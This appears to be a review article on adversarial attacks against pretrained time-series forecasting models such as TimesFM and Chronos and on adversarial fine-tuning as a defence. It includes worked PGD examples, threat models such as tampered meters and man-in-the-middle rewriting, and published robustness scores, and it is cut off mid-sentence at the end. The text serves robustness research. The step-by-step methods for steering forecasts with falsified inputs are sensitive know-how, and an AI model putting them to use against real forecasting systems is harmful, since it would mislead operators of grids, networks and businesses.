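# Adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained forecasting models and its transfer to new domains

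## Pretrained forecasting models and attacks on their inputs

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a pretrained forecasting model a little further on deliberately altered inputs, so that such alterations change its forecasts less. A pretrained forecasting model is a neural network that a developer trains once on time series from many fields, and that other people then apply to their own series, such as electricity demand, road traffic or shop sales. Many papers call these models "time-series foundation models".

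Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, showed that small, well-chosen changes to recent input data can cause large errors in the forecasts of pretrained models. The second version of their preprint, from December 2025, added experiments with adversarial fine-tuning as a defence. There is little other direct evidence on this defence. It is largely an open question whether a model that has learned to withstand altered electricity data also withstands altered sales data. This matters because the appeal of these models is that they don't need retraining for each new use.

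### From a context to a forecast

A forecasting model takes the past values of a series (the context) and predicts future steps (the horizon). A point forecast gives one value for each future step. A probabilistic forecast describes a distribution, often through quantiles such as the 0.9 quantile, which the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. Older methods fit a separate model to each series or dataset. A pretrained model can instead work zero-shot, which *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) defines as forecasting a dataset the model has not seen, without further training. Its parameters stay fixed, so all information specific to the new series must come from the context. Anyone who can change the context can therefore influence the forecast.

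Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos both appeared in 2024, and their original designs differ at nearly every step.

TimesFM first standardises the context by subtracting the mean (11.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 1.12), which gives −1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and 1.34. It reverses this operation on the forecast at the end. After standardising, it groups the values into patches of 32 consecutive time steps (a real context is much longer than four readings) and turns each patch into one vector. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, predicts the next values from the sequence of vectors. The early versions produced a point forecast one patch at a time, adding each new patch to the input before predicting the next.

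Chronos treats a series as if it were text. As *Chronos* (2024) explains, the model divides each value by the mean absolute value of the context,

$$s=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}|x_i|,\qquad \tilde{x}_i=\frac{x_i}{s},$$

where $L$ is the length of the context. For the four readings $s$ is 11.5 and the scaled values are 0.87, 1.04, 0.96 and 1.13. The model then sorts each scaled value into one of $B$ bins and handles the number of the bin as a token, as a language model handles a word. Its output is a probability for every bin. It draws one bin from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats, and many such runs together make a probabilistic forecast. In the default configuration, according to *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025), the bins cover roughly −15s to 15s and their centres lie $30s/(B-1)$ apart. With 4,000 bins that spacing is about 0.09 in the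 example, so shifting a reading by half a unit carries it across five or six bins. The binning does not hide such a change from the model. It does get in the way of attacks that follow slopes, since rounding into bins works like a staircase, flat almost everywhere.

Both designs have since changed and become more alike. TimesFM-3 (Jain and Sen, 2026), announced on 31 August 2026, still uses patches but predicts the whole horizon in a single pass and adds quantile forecasts. Chronos-2, from October 2025, no longer uses bins. It standardises the context, applies an inverse hyperbolic sine to compress extreme values, and works on patches.

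| | TimesFM, early versions | Chronos (2024) | TimesFM-3 | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | mean and standard deviation | mean absolute value | per-series normalisation | mean and standard deviation, then inverse sinh |
| Unit of input | patch of 32 steps | one binned value | patch of 32 steps | patch |
| Output | point forecast | probabilities over bins | point forecast and 9 quantiles | 21 quantiles |
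| Decoding | patch by patch | value by value | single pass | single pass |
| Parameters | 200 or 500 million | 8 to 710 million | 330 million | 120 million |

The change in Chronos removes an obstacle to attacks. Zhang and colleagues could not run the standard gradient attack on the original model because of its bins, but every step of Chronos-2, from the scaling to the quantiles, has a usable gradient. The newest version of a model is not always the one in use, however. According to Google Research's *TimesFM* package page, the TimesFM 3.0 weights are currently restricted to non-commercial, non-production use, while version 2.5 and earlier versions remain under a permissive licence. A firm that runs TimesFM on its own machines is therefore likely to be using an older version.

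### What counts as a domain

A domain is a source of series with its own patterns and sampling rate, such as hourly electricity load or daily retail sales. The sampling rate is part of the definition because the models work in time steps, not hours. A context of 128 values covers more than five days of hourly readings but only 32 hours of quarter-hourly readings, which is little more than one daily cycle.

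Published domain labels are often coarser than the definition above. Zhang and colleagues drew eight datasets from GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark, and three of them (solar output, electricity and a set of transformer measurements) are all labelled "energy". Solar output falls to zero every night and electricity consumption does not, so they are separate domains by that definition, although transfer between them would count as within-domain if judged by the label.

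Adversarial fine-tuning involves three sets of data, used for pretraining, adversarial fine-tuning and testing. A test is in-domain if its data come from the same domain as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-domain otherwise, regardless of the pretraining data. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on electricity, traffic and sales data, then adversarially fine-tunes it on electricity data alone. A test on later electricity readings is in-domain, but a test on sales data is out-of-domain even though the pretraining data included plenty of sales data, because the model was never trained on altered sales data.

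Out-of-domain is also different from zero-shot. Zero-shot means that the model was not trained on any of the test dataset, though developers vary in how strictly they apply this. According to its model card, Amazon's *Chronos-2* was pretrained on data that exclude the test portions of datasets overlapping with GIFT-Eval. The model has therefore not seen the test windows, but it may have been trained on earlier parts of the same series.

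### The attacker

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. A claim that a model is robust has little meaning without one.

An untargeted attack tries to make the forecast as wrong as possible, in any direction. A targeted attack steers it towards a path the attacker chooses. Zhang and colleagues build such paths from the model's own clean forecast $\hat{x}_\tau$ using $y_\tau = a\,\hat{x}_\tau + c(\tau)$. A positive $a$ stretches or shrinks the forecast, and a negative $a$ flips it. With $a=1$, a steadily growing $c(\tau)$ adds a drift, and a $c(\tau)$ that is nonzero only at certain steps shifts only those steps. A supplier who wants a buyer to over-order slightly every week would find a gentle drift more useful than a wild forecast that someone notices.

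In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's parameters to compute gradients, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the forecasts. The weights of both TimesFM and Chronos are free to download, so an attacker has white-box access if a company runs one of these models unmodified and the attacker correctly guesses which one.

The perturbation budget limits how many values the attacker may change and by how much. Zhang and colleagues write the set of permitted perturbations as

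$$\mathcal{S}=\{\delta\in\mathbb{R}^L:\ \|\delta\|_0\le rL,\ \ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\}.$$

The first condition allows at most a share $r$ of the $L$ context values to differ from the originals, and the second limits the change in each value to at most $\epsilon$. By default, the attack changes the last $rL$ values, to which the forecasts were most sensitive in their gradient analysis. In their main experiments, $r$ and $\epsilon$ each take the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

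To make budgets comparable between series, they multiply $\epsilon$ by the variance of the context. Taken literally, this does not make them fully comparable, because variance has squared units. Expressing the same series in units one tenth the size makes its values ten times as large but the permitted change a hundred times as large. Multiplying by the standard deviation would have avoided this. On a series with variance 1, the two scalings agree, and the largest budget lets the attacker move every reading by a full standard deviation. A person looking at a chart might well notice a change of that size, so "small" describes the lower budgets better than the upper ones.

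An attacker could tamper with a meter or compromise a sensor so that it reports slightly false readings, or use a man-in-the-middle attack to rewrite the data on its way to the model. These attacks could affect real systems. InfluxData (2026) announced Chronos-2 as a built-in feature of a database service on Amazon's cloud, and gave the example of software that forecasts peak power demand from consumption history and recommends shifting loads. A false history could lead to unnecessary load shifts. Zhang and colleagues altered the inputs directly in software and did not break into any such system.

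Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* that the attacker's route to the input also determines which perturbations are possible. A forecaster that runs every hour on the last 128 readings uses each reading 128 times, first as the newest value in the context and finally as the oldest. Standard attacks treat each context separately, so they give the same reading a different false value each time. A tampered sensor cannot do this because it reports each reading only once, and that value stays in the record. Su and colleagues therefore require each timestamp to have the same perturbation in every context that contains it, which they find by summing the gradients from those contexts. The constraint matters less for a man-in-the-middle attacker if the client sends its full history with every request, because the attacker can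 then rewrite all of it each time. Results from unconstrained attacks apply to that kind of attacker and probably overstate what a single tampered sensor can do.

### Finding the worst perturbation

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the context, $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of forecast error such as the mean squared error, and $y$ a reference path. The attacker looks for

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ g(\delta),\qquad g(\delta)=\sigma\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

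The attack is untargeted when $\sigma=+1$, pushing the forecast away from $y$, and targeted when $\sigma=-1$, pulling the forecast towards $y$. For an untargeted attack, the natural reference is the true future, which Su and colleagues use in their objective. A live attacker does not have the true future, so Zhang and colleagues use the model's clean forecast instead.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box method for this search. It repeats the update

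$$\delta^{k+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{k}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,g(\delta^{k})\big)\Big).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each context value raises $g$. The sign function keeps only that direction, the step size $\alpha$ sets how far each value moves, and the projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ brings the result back within the budget. If the attacker has fixed in advance which values may change, the projection clips each of those changes at $\pm\epsilon$ and leaves the rest of the context unchanged.

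The four readings from before, 10, 12, 11 and 13, will do for an example. In place of a neural network, take a toy model that forecasts one step as

$$f(x)=0.2x_1+0.3x_2-0.5x_3+1.0x_4,$$

which gives 13.1. The budget has $r=0.5$, so only the last two readings may change. With $\epsilon=0.4$ and a variance of 1.25, each may move by at most 0.5.

The reference is the clean forecast, so at $\delta=0$ the squared error is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. PGD therefore has to start from a random point inside the budget, which it usually does anyway to avoid getting stuck. Suppose the random start is +0.1 on the third reading and +0.3 on the fourth. The forecast becomes 13.35, off by 0.25. The gradient of the squared error is 2 × 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.25 for the third reading and 2 × 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.5 for the fourth, so the signs are minus and plus. A step of $\alpha=0.3$ takes the perturbation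 to −0.2 and +0.6. The second value exceeds the limit, so the projection cuts it to +0.5. The context is now 10, 12, 10.8, 13.5 and the forecast is 13.7, off by 0.6. One more step reaches −0.5 and +0.5 and moves the forecast to 13.85, the largest change possible within this budget.

The toy model is linear, so its slopes never change and the search ends almost immediately. In a transformer, the slopes change with every step, so Zhang and colleagues run 300 iterations with a step size of 0.05.

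Black-box search cannot use the model's gradients. Zeroth-order optimisation estimates them by changing context values one at a time and measuring how the forecast changes, so a full gradient on a context of 128 values takes at least 128 queries. SimBA tries a step in a random direction (a single reading, a smooth wave or a short wavelet), keeps it if it helps the attack, and otherwise tries the opposite direction.

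### Noise, outliers, poisoning and shift

Random noise of the same size does much less harm over many readings, because its effects mostly cancel. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, the worst perturbation moves the forecast by $\epsilon\sum|w_i|$, whereas changes of size $\epsilon$ with random signs move it by about $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. The gap is small for the two readings above (0.75 against 0.56). Over 128 readings with weights of equal size, the worst case is more than eleven times the typical one, so a model that handles noisy sensors well can still fail badly under attack.

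Forecasting models often have some protection against outliers, which are large and few. Chronos-2, for example, applies an inverse hyperbolic sine that turns a reading ten standard deviations above the mean into a value of about 3. The function barely changes values close to the mean, so it does little to reduce a perturbation that moves an ordinary reading by a fraction of a standard deviation.

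Poisoning corrupts a model's training data so that the model learns the wrong parameters. An adversarial perturbation alters the input at the time of use without changing the parameters. One false reading can serve as both if the operator stores it and later fine-tunes the model on the stored data.

Distribution shift is the hardest of these to separate from an attack. It comes from a real change, such as a new tariff that moves demand into the night or a shop closing, and the forecast should follow it. The problem is easier in image classification, because a faint change to the pixels of a cat picture still leaves a cat in it, and ignoring the change is nearly always right. In a time series, a rise of half a unit in the latest reading may come from a tampered meter or be the start of a real increase, and the model receives the same number in both cases.

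## How much attacks change the forecasts of undefended models

The first version of the study by Zhang and colleagues, from May 2025, has the most detailed measurements. They compared the forecast errors of six pretrained models before and after an attack, using the developers' released parameters unchanged. On solar data, the error of TimesFM rose to about fifty times its normal level, while the error of UniTS rose by only about a third under the same attack budgets.

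### The test and its score

The six models included TimesFM and Chronos, in versions older than TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2. Moirai and UniTS both read patches and predict the whole horizon at once. Moirai produces a distribution, while UniTS produces a point forecast and was pretrained on several tasks together. TimeMoE is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each input through only a few of its many sub-networks. TabPFN-TS adapts a model built for ordinary data tables to time series.

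The eight datasets were the three energy sets already mentioned, plus road traffic in Seattle, monitoring data from a cloud service, weather in Jena, births in the United States and shop sales. Every context had 128 values. The models predicted 48 steps ahead on hourly and finer data, 30 on daily data, and 8 or 12 on weekly and monthly data.

TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai were attacked with PGD. PGD cannot be used on Chronos and TabPFN-TS because they use bins, so these two were tested only with black-box attacks. All six models were tested with SimBA, the black-box random search.

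The study measures error mainly as the sum of the absolute errors over the horizon divided by the sum of the absolute true values. An error of 0.27 on electricity data therefore means that the forecast misses by 27% of average consumption. To compare models with different clean errors, Zhang and colleagues introduced the relative error deviation (RED). For an untargeted attack it is

$$\mathrm{RED}=\frac{E_{\text{attacked}}-E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}}},$$

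with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A RED of 0 means that the attack had no effect, and a RED of 1 means that it doubled the error.

Earlier, the toy model forecast 13.1 from the true readings and 13.85 from the altered ones. If the next reading is 12.6, the clean error is 0.5, the attacked error is 1.25 and RED is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. If it is 13.0, the clean error is 0.1 and the same perturbation gives a RED of 7.5. If it is 14, the attack has improved the forecast and RED is about −0.83.

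As the middle case shows, RED can be high simply because the clean forecast was very good. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and also plot the absolute errors. In their results for TimesFM, RED under PGD was almost the same on Seattle traffic (27.45) and electricity (27.25), but the clean errors were 0.07 and 0.27, so the attacked errors come to about 2 and 7.6.

The definition also leaves unspecified the reference against which error is measured. If the reference were the model's clean forecast, as it is in the attack, the clean error would be zero and RED would be enormous for any attack. The published values must therefore measure error against what actually happened. The small negative score for UniTS on the births data (−0.01) supports this reading, since an attack can't reduce an error that is already zero.

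### Untargeted attacks

Each score in the study is an average over sixteen budgets, which combine four values of $r$ (the share of readings changed) with four values of $\epsilon$ (the limit on each change). The table gives the range and simple mean of these scores over the eight datasets.

| Model | RED under PGD | Mean | RED under SimBA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 33.1 | 0.96 to 3.99 | 2.2 |
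| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.9 | 0.06 to 0.72 | 0.4 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | 0.5 | −0.01 to 0.23 | 0.1 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.3 | 0.37 to 1.60 | 0.8 |
| TabPFN-TS | not applicable | | 0.52 to 2.50 | 1.4 |
| Chronos | not applicable | | 0.05 to 1.11 | 0.4 |

TimesFM scored far outside the range of the other models. It scored 14.59 on the cloud-monitoring data, where its clean forecasts were already poor, and between 27 and 49 on the other seven datasets. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the models with a measure for probabilistic forecasts, the ranking hardly changed.

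The obvious design features don't explain this result, because TimesFM shares them with other models. All four models attacked with PGD use the same reversible normalisation, TimeMoE also predicts step by step, and UniTS and Moirai also read patches. Accuracy doesn't explain it either, although Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate models were often more vulnerable. UniTS was nearly as accurate as TimesFM on electricity (an error of 0.28 against 0.27), and PGD raised its error only to about 0.33.

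SimBA, which works without gradients, roughly tripled TimesFM's error on average, while PGD, which uses them, multiplied it by more than thirty. The weights of TimesFM are public, so an attacker can compute the gradients PGD needs if the target runs the model unmodified. However, an electricity forecast that misses by seven times average consumption would be hard to overlook, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden would have to do much less damage than PGD can.

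On TimeMoE, by contrast, SimBA did more damage than PGD on all eight datasets, even though PGD has more information to work with. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism that picks the sub-networks disrupts the gradients. This would be a case of gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations exist but the gradients are a poor guide to them. A white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and run SimBA, so TimeMoE's low PGD scores are a poor measure of its worst case.

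UniTS did well against both attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training on several tasks, citing earlier work that linked such training to robustness. They did not compare UniTS with a version trained only on forecasting, so this explanation is untested. The targeted attacks also give some reason to doubt that PGD found the worst perturbations for UniTS.

The other black-box method, zeroth-order optimisation, was the weakest attack, probably because it was limited to 500 queries. Each step takes at least 128 queries, so the limit allows at most three complete steps. At the study's step size of 0.05, plain sign steps can move a reading by at most 0.15, well short of the nominal limit of 0.5 in that comparison. 500 queries are therefore too few to test whether the models resist this method.

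### Steering a forecast towards a target

For targeted attacks, RED has the opposite sign. It is the share of the distance between the clean forecast and the attacker's target that the attack removes, so 1 means the attacked forecast matches the target and 0 means it is no closer than the clean forecast.

Under PGD, TimesFM was the easiest model to steer. The attack removed 58% of the distance to the target when the target was the forecast turned upside down, 70% when it was the forecast at half its size, and 78 to 80% when it was a steady drift. For Moirai, the attack removed 48 to 64% on the same targets. SimBA removed 37 to 69% of the distance for TimeMoE and TabPFN-TS but barely moved Chronos, whose scores lay between −0.14 and 0.06. Increasing the attack budget brought forecasts closer to the target only up to a threshold, beyond which they sometimes overshot it.

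Drifts are the more worrying result in practice, because a steadily growing error of a few per cent looks like a trend and gives a reader no obvious reason to question the forecast.

Attacks scored much worse when the target changed only part of the forecast. For a shift in the last quarter of the horizon, PGD scored 0.29 on TimesFM, 0.01 on Moirai, −3.8 on TimeMoE and −6.2 on UniTS. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the models smooth over neighbouring values, which makes it hard to change one stretch on its own.

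Some of the gap comes from how RED is calculated. Suppose the target shifts a quarter of the steps by some amount, and the attack moves every step by that amount. This removes the error on the targeted quarter of the horizon but adds the same error to each of the other three quarters, so the total error triples and RED is −2. If the target shifts half of the steps, the same movement gives a RED of 0. Movement outside the targeted steps therefore lowers RED more when the target covers fewer steps.

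A score of −6.2 needs another explanation, though. The attacker can always leave the context unchanged, which scores 0. If the search minimises squared error and never ends worse than it started, the absolute error can at most double for a constant shift of one quarter of the horizon, so RED can't fall below −1. PGD on UniTS must therefore have ended worse than it started. Since the search failed so badly at steering UniTS, it may also have missed perturbations that would raise the model's error, which makes the low untargeted scores weaker evidence of robustness.

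### Position, context length, model size and transfer

Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient of the attack objective for each reading in the context and recorded the 25 positions with the largest values. These positions clustered among the most recent readings. In the second version of the study, with an abstract revised in December 2025, they keep this finding and call it "horizon-proximal brittleness". Moirai was also sensitive at certain fixed positions, possibly because of its patches.

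A good forecaster should give recent readings more weight, so sensitivity to them is not in itself a defect. But it does let an attacker change fewer readings. With $r=0.25$, the attacker changes only the last 32, which cover eight hours in quarter-hourly electricity data.

Longer contexts improved the clean forecasts but made the attacks more damaging. In one setting with PGD, $r=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, extending the context from 128 to 512 values raised the attacked error more than sevenfold. The second version also reports that longer contexts increase vulnerability. But in the first version's comparison, the attacker also alters more readings in the longer context, 256 instead of 64, because $r$ is a share. A longer context may also cover more varied conditions and so have a higher variance, which would increase the permitted change in each reading. An attacker who can falsify only a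 fixed number of readings might gain much less from a longer context, or even lose influence if the model spreads its attention over more values.

The evidence on model size is weaker. Under PGD, larger versions of a model were generally more vulnerable than smaller ones, but the 200-million-parameter TimesFM was more vulnerable than the 500-million-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this exception to the larger model's poor clean accuracy, which lowers RED by raising its denominator. Under SimBA, they found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability. The PGD comparison included only two or three sizes per model family, and the abstract of the paper's second version omits model size from its list of vulnerability patterns.

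Short-term forecasts mostly had higher RED than medium- and long-term ones, possibly for the same reason. Long-term forecasts are less accurate to begin with, so an equal rise in error gives a lower RED. Moirai was the exception and became much more vulnerable over long horizons.

The second version adds a finding on transfer between models, which occurs when a perturbation computed on one model also damages the forecasts of another. The abstract describes this transfer as weak and concludes that each model has its own ways of failing. If so, an attacker who guesses the wrong model gains little, and a company that keeps its choice of model secret has some protection. That protection is limited because an attacker who can query the real system doesn't need transfer. The finding is about using the same perturbation on different models, so it doesn't show whether adversarial fine-tuning on one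 domain protects the same model on another.

### How small the perturbations are

The first version limits each change to $\epsilon$ times the variance of the context, so the limit, measured in standard deviations, depends on the units of the data. For the readings 10, 12, 11 and 13, $\epsilon=0.25$ allows changes of up to 0.31, or 0.28 standard deviations. If the readings are multiplied by ten, it allows changes of up to 31.25, or 2.8 standard deviations, which is more than the range of the readings. Without an attack, a model that standardises its input produces the same forecast for both series apart from the units, but its robustness score would differ.

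The published results suggest that Zhang and colleagues did not apply the rule to raw data. The United States records roughly ten thousand births a day, with thousands fewer at weekends, so the variance of the daily series is in the millions. If the rule were applied to these counts, even the smallest value of $\epsilon$ would let the attacker change a day's count by hundreds of thousands. It's hard to see how UniTS could have a RED of only 0.06 under such an attack. The step size also suggests that the data were not raw. In 300 steps of 0.05, the attack can move a reading by at most 15 from where the search starts, which would hardly matter for daily births but is ample for data with a standard deviation of about 1.

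The researchers therefore probably rescaled the data before the attack. If they rescaled each context separately, the variance is 1 and the rule has no effect. If they rescaled each dataset as a whole, the problem remains but is smaller. At the largest budget, the rule then allows changes of up to 0.2 standard deviations in a calm context with a standard deviation of 0.2, and up to 2 standard deviations in a turbulent one with a standard deviation of 2.

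This weakens comparisons between datasets and between context lengths, but not between models on the same dataset, because every model faces the same contexts and limits. The rule therefore can't explain the gap between TimesFM and the other models.

The abstract of the second version calls the budgets "normalized", which could refer to either the variance or the standard deviation. It also calls the error measures scale-invariant, which is true of the normalised error and of RED, but a scale-invariant score doesn't correct for a budget that depends on the scale.

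Where the variance is 1, $\epsilon$ is in standard deviations. If electricity demand follows a smooth daily wave, its lowest and highest points are about 2.8 standard deviations apart. With $\epsilon=0.25$ the attacker can shift a reading by about 9% of that difference, which could pass for ordinary variation. With $\epsilon=1$ the shift is 35%, enough to make a quiet hour look moderately busy. The main scores average over both values, so they don't show the effects of subtle and crude attacks separately. Some of the plots of steered forecasts in the first version use values of $\epsilon$ as high as 5, which is a large change.

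### Attacks through queries and in real time

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also found that chosen perturbations reduced accuracy far more than random noise did, across several datasets. They had no access to gradients. They attacked forecasters that use language models, including LLMTime, which writes a series out as text and has a general language model continue it, and TimeLLM, which adapts a language model to time series. They ran LLMTime with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa and Mistral. They also attacked TimeGPT, a pretrained forecasting model that its developer offers as a commercial service.

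The most relevant case is TimeGPT, which was vulnerable to attack even though its users send their data to a service and never see its parameters.

Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, a catalogue run by a company that sells security tests, outlines the method. The attacker sends the context once unchanged and once with a small random signal added, then measures how far each forecast is from a target of pure random noise. The difference between the two distances, divided by the random signal, estimates the gradient. The attacker then moves every reading by a fixed amount according to the sign of that estimate.

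This method needs far fewer queries than zeroth-order optimisation, only two per estimate, but it is crude. The difference between the two forecasts' losses is a single number, so dividing it by the random signal can only keep that signal's pattern of signs or reverse all of them. If Promptfoo's outline is complete, one step amounts to choosing a random pattern or its reverse, whichever works better for the attacker. In a roughly linear model, this would change the forecast no more than typical noise of the same size, although always in the direction the attacker wants. The large advantage over noise that Liu and colleagues report would then have to come from repeated steps or from forecasters that react very unevenly to their input.

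In all of these attacks, the attacker can rewrite the context freely. Someone who tampers with a live data source has less freedom. Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil studied attacks on forecasts of mobile network capacity needs under three limits: successive inputs overlap, the attacker cannot change readings that the system has already received, and future traffic is unknown. Their attacker estimates the coming traffic load, queries the target model, and applies the perturbation expected to do the most harm. Su, Bao and Zhang address the overlap by requiring each timestamp to carry the same false value in every context. The ban on changing past readings restricts the attacker further, who must commit to each false reading before the next one arrives.

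These limits make a large difference for slow data. With $r=1$, an attack on 128 weekly sales figures falsifies nearly two and a half years of records, and even with $r=0.25$ it covers 32 weeks. An intruder who can rewrite the stored sales history could make these changes all at once. An intruder who can only falsify each new figure as it is recorded would need to start more than seven months before the forecast and choose the early figures without knowing the later ones. PGD chooses all 32 figures together using the whole context, so its scores on weekly data apply to the intruder with access to the stored history.

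## How adversarial fine-tuning works

In the first version of their study, Zhang and colleagues measured the damage from attacks but left defences to future work. They named three candidates: adversarial training, detection of altered inputs, and certified robustness (a proof that no permitted change can do more than a stated amount of harm).

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small:

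$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a context, $y$ is what actually followed it, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the training examples come from. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed an attacker inside this average. They wrote their objective for image classifiers. For a forecaster it becomes

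$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the untargeted attack described earlier, with the true future as the reference. The outer minimisation is over the model's parameters, to keep the forecast error small even under the worst permitted perturbation. The attacker chooses $\delta$ after the parameters are fixed, so a model can't do well on this objective just because the attacker guesses badly.

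Adversarial training means training a model on this objective. Adversarial fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model's parameters and runs briefly, in the hope of keeping what the model learned from a much larger collection of time series.

If the loss is small for every permitted perturbation, no permitted attack can do much harm, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. This is a stronger property than resistance to a list of known attacks, but it holds only within the budget $\mathcal{S}$. Because the objective averages the loss only over $\mathcal{D}$, it does not limit the damage to contexts unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

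It also depends on finding the true worst case, which nobody can do exactly for a large neural network. To test whether PGD comes close, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but with almost the same loss. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients won't do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated, much worse perturbations could exist. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 46% of the images in a harder dataset of small photographs.

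There is less reason to trust PGD on forecasting models. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on every dataset. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) examines Spacetime, a forecaster that carries a running summary of the series from step to step, and reports that attacks that did not use the model caused at least 33% more absolute error than PGD with a small step size. A model trained against a weak search learns to withstand only the perturbations that the search finds.

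### One round of training

Each round of adversarial fine-tuning has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of windows from the fine-tuning data. Each window holds a context and the values that followed it.
2. Hold the model's parameters fixed and run PGD on each context, from a random point inside the budget, to find a perturbation that raises the loss.
3. Forecast from the perturbed contexts and compute the loss against the target.
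4. Hold the perturbations fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and move the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

The next round needs new perturbations, because the old ones exploited parameters that have since changed.

Step 4 can hold the perturbations fixed, even though the worst perturbation depends on the parameters, if the search has found the true maximum. A small change in the parameters shifts the worst perturbation slightly, but at a maximum such a shift has almost no effect on the loss, so the gradient calculation can leave it out. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, makes this precise. If the search stopped short of the maximum, the update trains the model against weaker perturbations than the worst case.

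The earlier toy model, $f(x)=0.2x_1+0.3x_2-0.5x_3+1.0x_4$, can illustrate one round of adversarial fine-tuning. PGD changed its context to 10, 12, 10.5 and 13.5. If the next reading was 12.6, this raises the error from 0.5 to 1.25. The gradient of the squared error with respect to each weight is 2 × 1.25 times the corresponding perturbed reading, which gives 25, 30, 26.25 and 33.75. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the weights become 0.1975, 0.297, −0.5026 and 0.9966.

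After this update, the clean error is about 0.37 and the attacked error about 1.12, both down by roughly 0.13. The distance the attack can move the forecast has hardly changed, from 0.75 to 0.7496. The round has mostly corrected an ordinary bias in the forecast, as training on the unaltered context would also have done. This happens because readings of about 12 are much larger than a perturbation of 0.5. On standardised readings, the perturbation makes up a larger part of each gradient and the model's sensitivity falls faster.

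### The linear case

For a linear forecaster, a short calculation replaces the search in step 2 and shows exactly what adversarial training rewards. Let the forecast be $w\cdot x$, with a clean error of $w\cdot x-y$. A perturbation adds $w\cdot\delta=\sum_i w_i\delta_i$ to this error. If each $\delta_i$ can be anything between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the attacker does best by moving every reading by the full $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. This shifts the forecast by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which is $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. Reversing every sign shifts it equally far the other way, so the attacker can always add to whatever error the forecast already has:

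$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)-y\big)^2=\big(|w\cdot x-y|+\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\big)^2.$$

In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove this for other kinds of limit too. For example, if the budget restricts the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the Euclidean length of $w$ replaces $\lVert w\rVert_1$.

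The error under attack is the sum of a fit term, which depends on the data, and a sensitivity term, which depends only on the weights and the budget. The table shows how these terms interact for three simple forecasting rules, using $\epsilon=0.1$ and two short series, one that climbs steadily and one that hovers around a level. Linear extrapolation continues the last step and forecasts $2x_t-x_{t-1}$, persistence repeats the latest reading, and the third rule averages the last two readings.

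| Rule | Weights on $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ | Sensitivity term | Error on 4, 5, then 6: clean, attacked | Error on 5.2, 5.0, then 5.1: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation | −1 and 2 | 0.3 | 0, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.6 |
| Persistence | 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 1, 1.1 | 0.1, 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5, 1.6 | 0, 0.1 |

Extrapolation is three times as sensitive as the other rules, but under attack it has the smallest error on the climbing series and the largest on the hovering series. Each rule's sensitivity is the same on both series, so the difference comes from how well the rules fit the data. Adversarial training would therefore keep extrapolation on climbing series and remove it on hovering series.

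The size of the budget also affects the choice. In rules of the form $x_t+a(x_t-x_{t-1})$, $a=0$ is persistence and $a=1$ is full extrapolation. On a series that rises by $g$ per step, the error under attack is $(1-a)g+\epsilon(1+2a)$, which falls as $a$ grows if $\epsilon$ is below $g/2$ and rises if $\epsilon$ is above it. With $g=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the best choice is to follow the trend completely. If the series rose by only 0.1 per step, persistence would be the best choice under the same budget, and training would teach the model to ignore a real trend because an attacker could fake it within that budget.

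Multiplying out the square makes the link to older statistical methods visible. With $e$ for the clean error,

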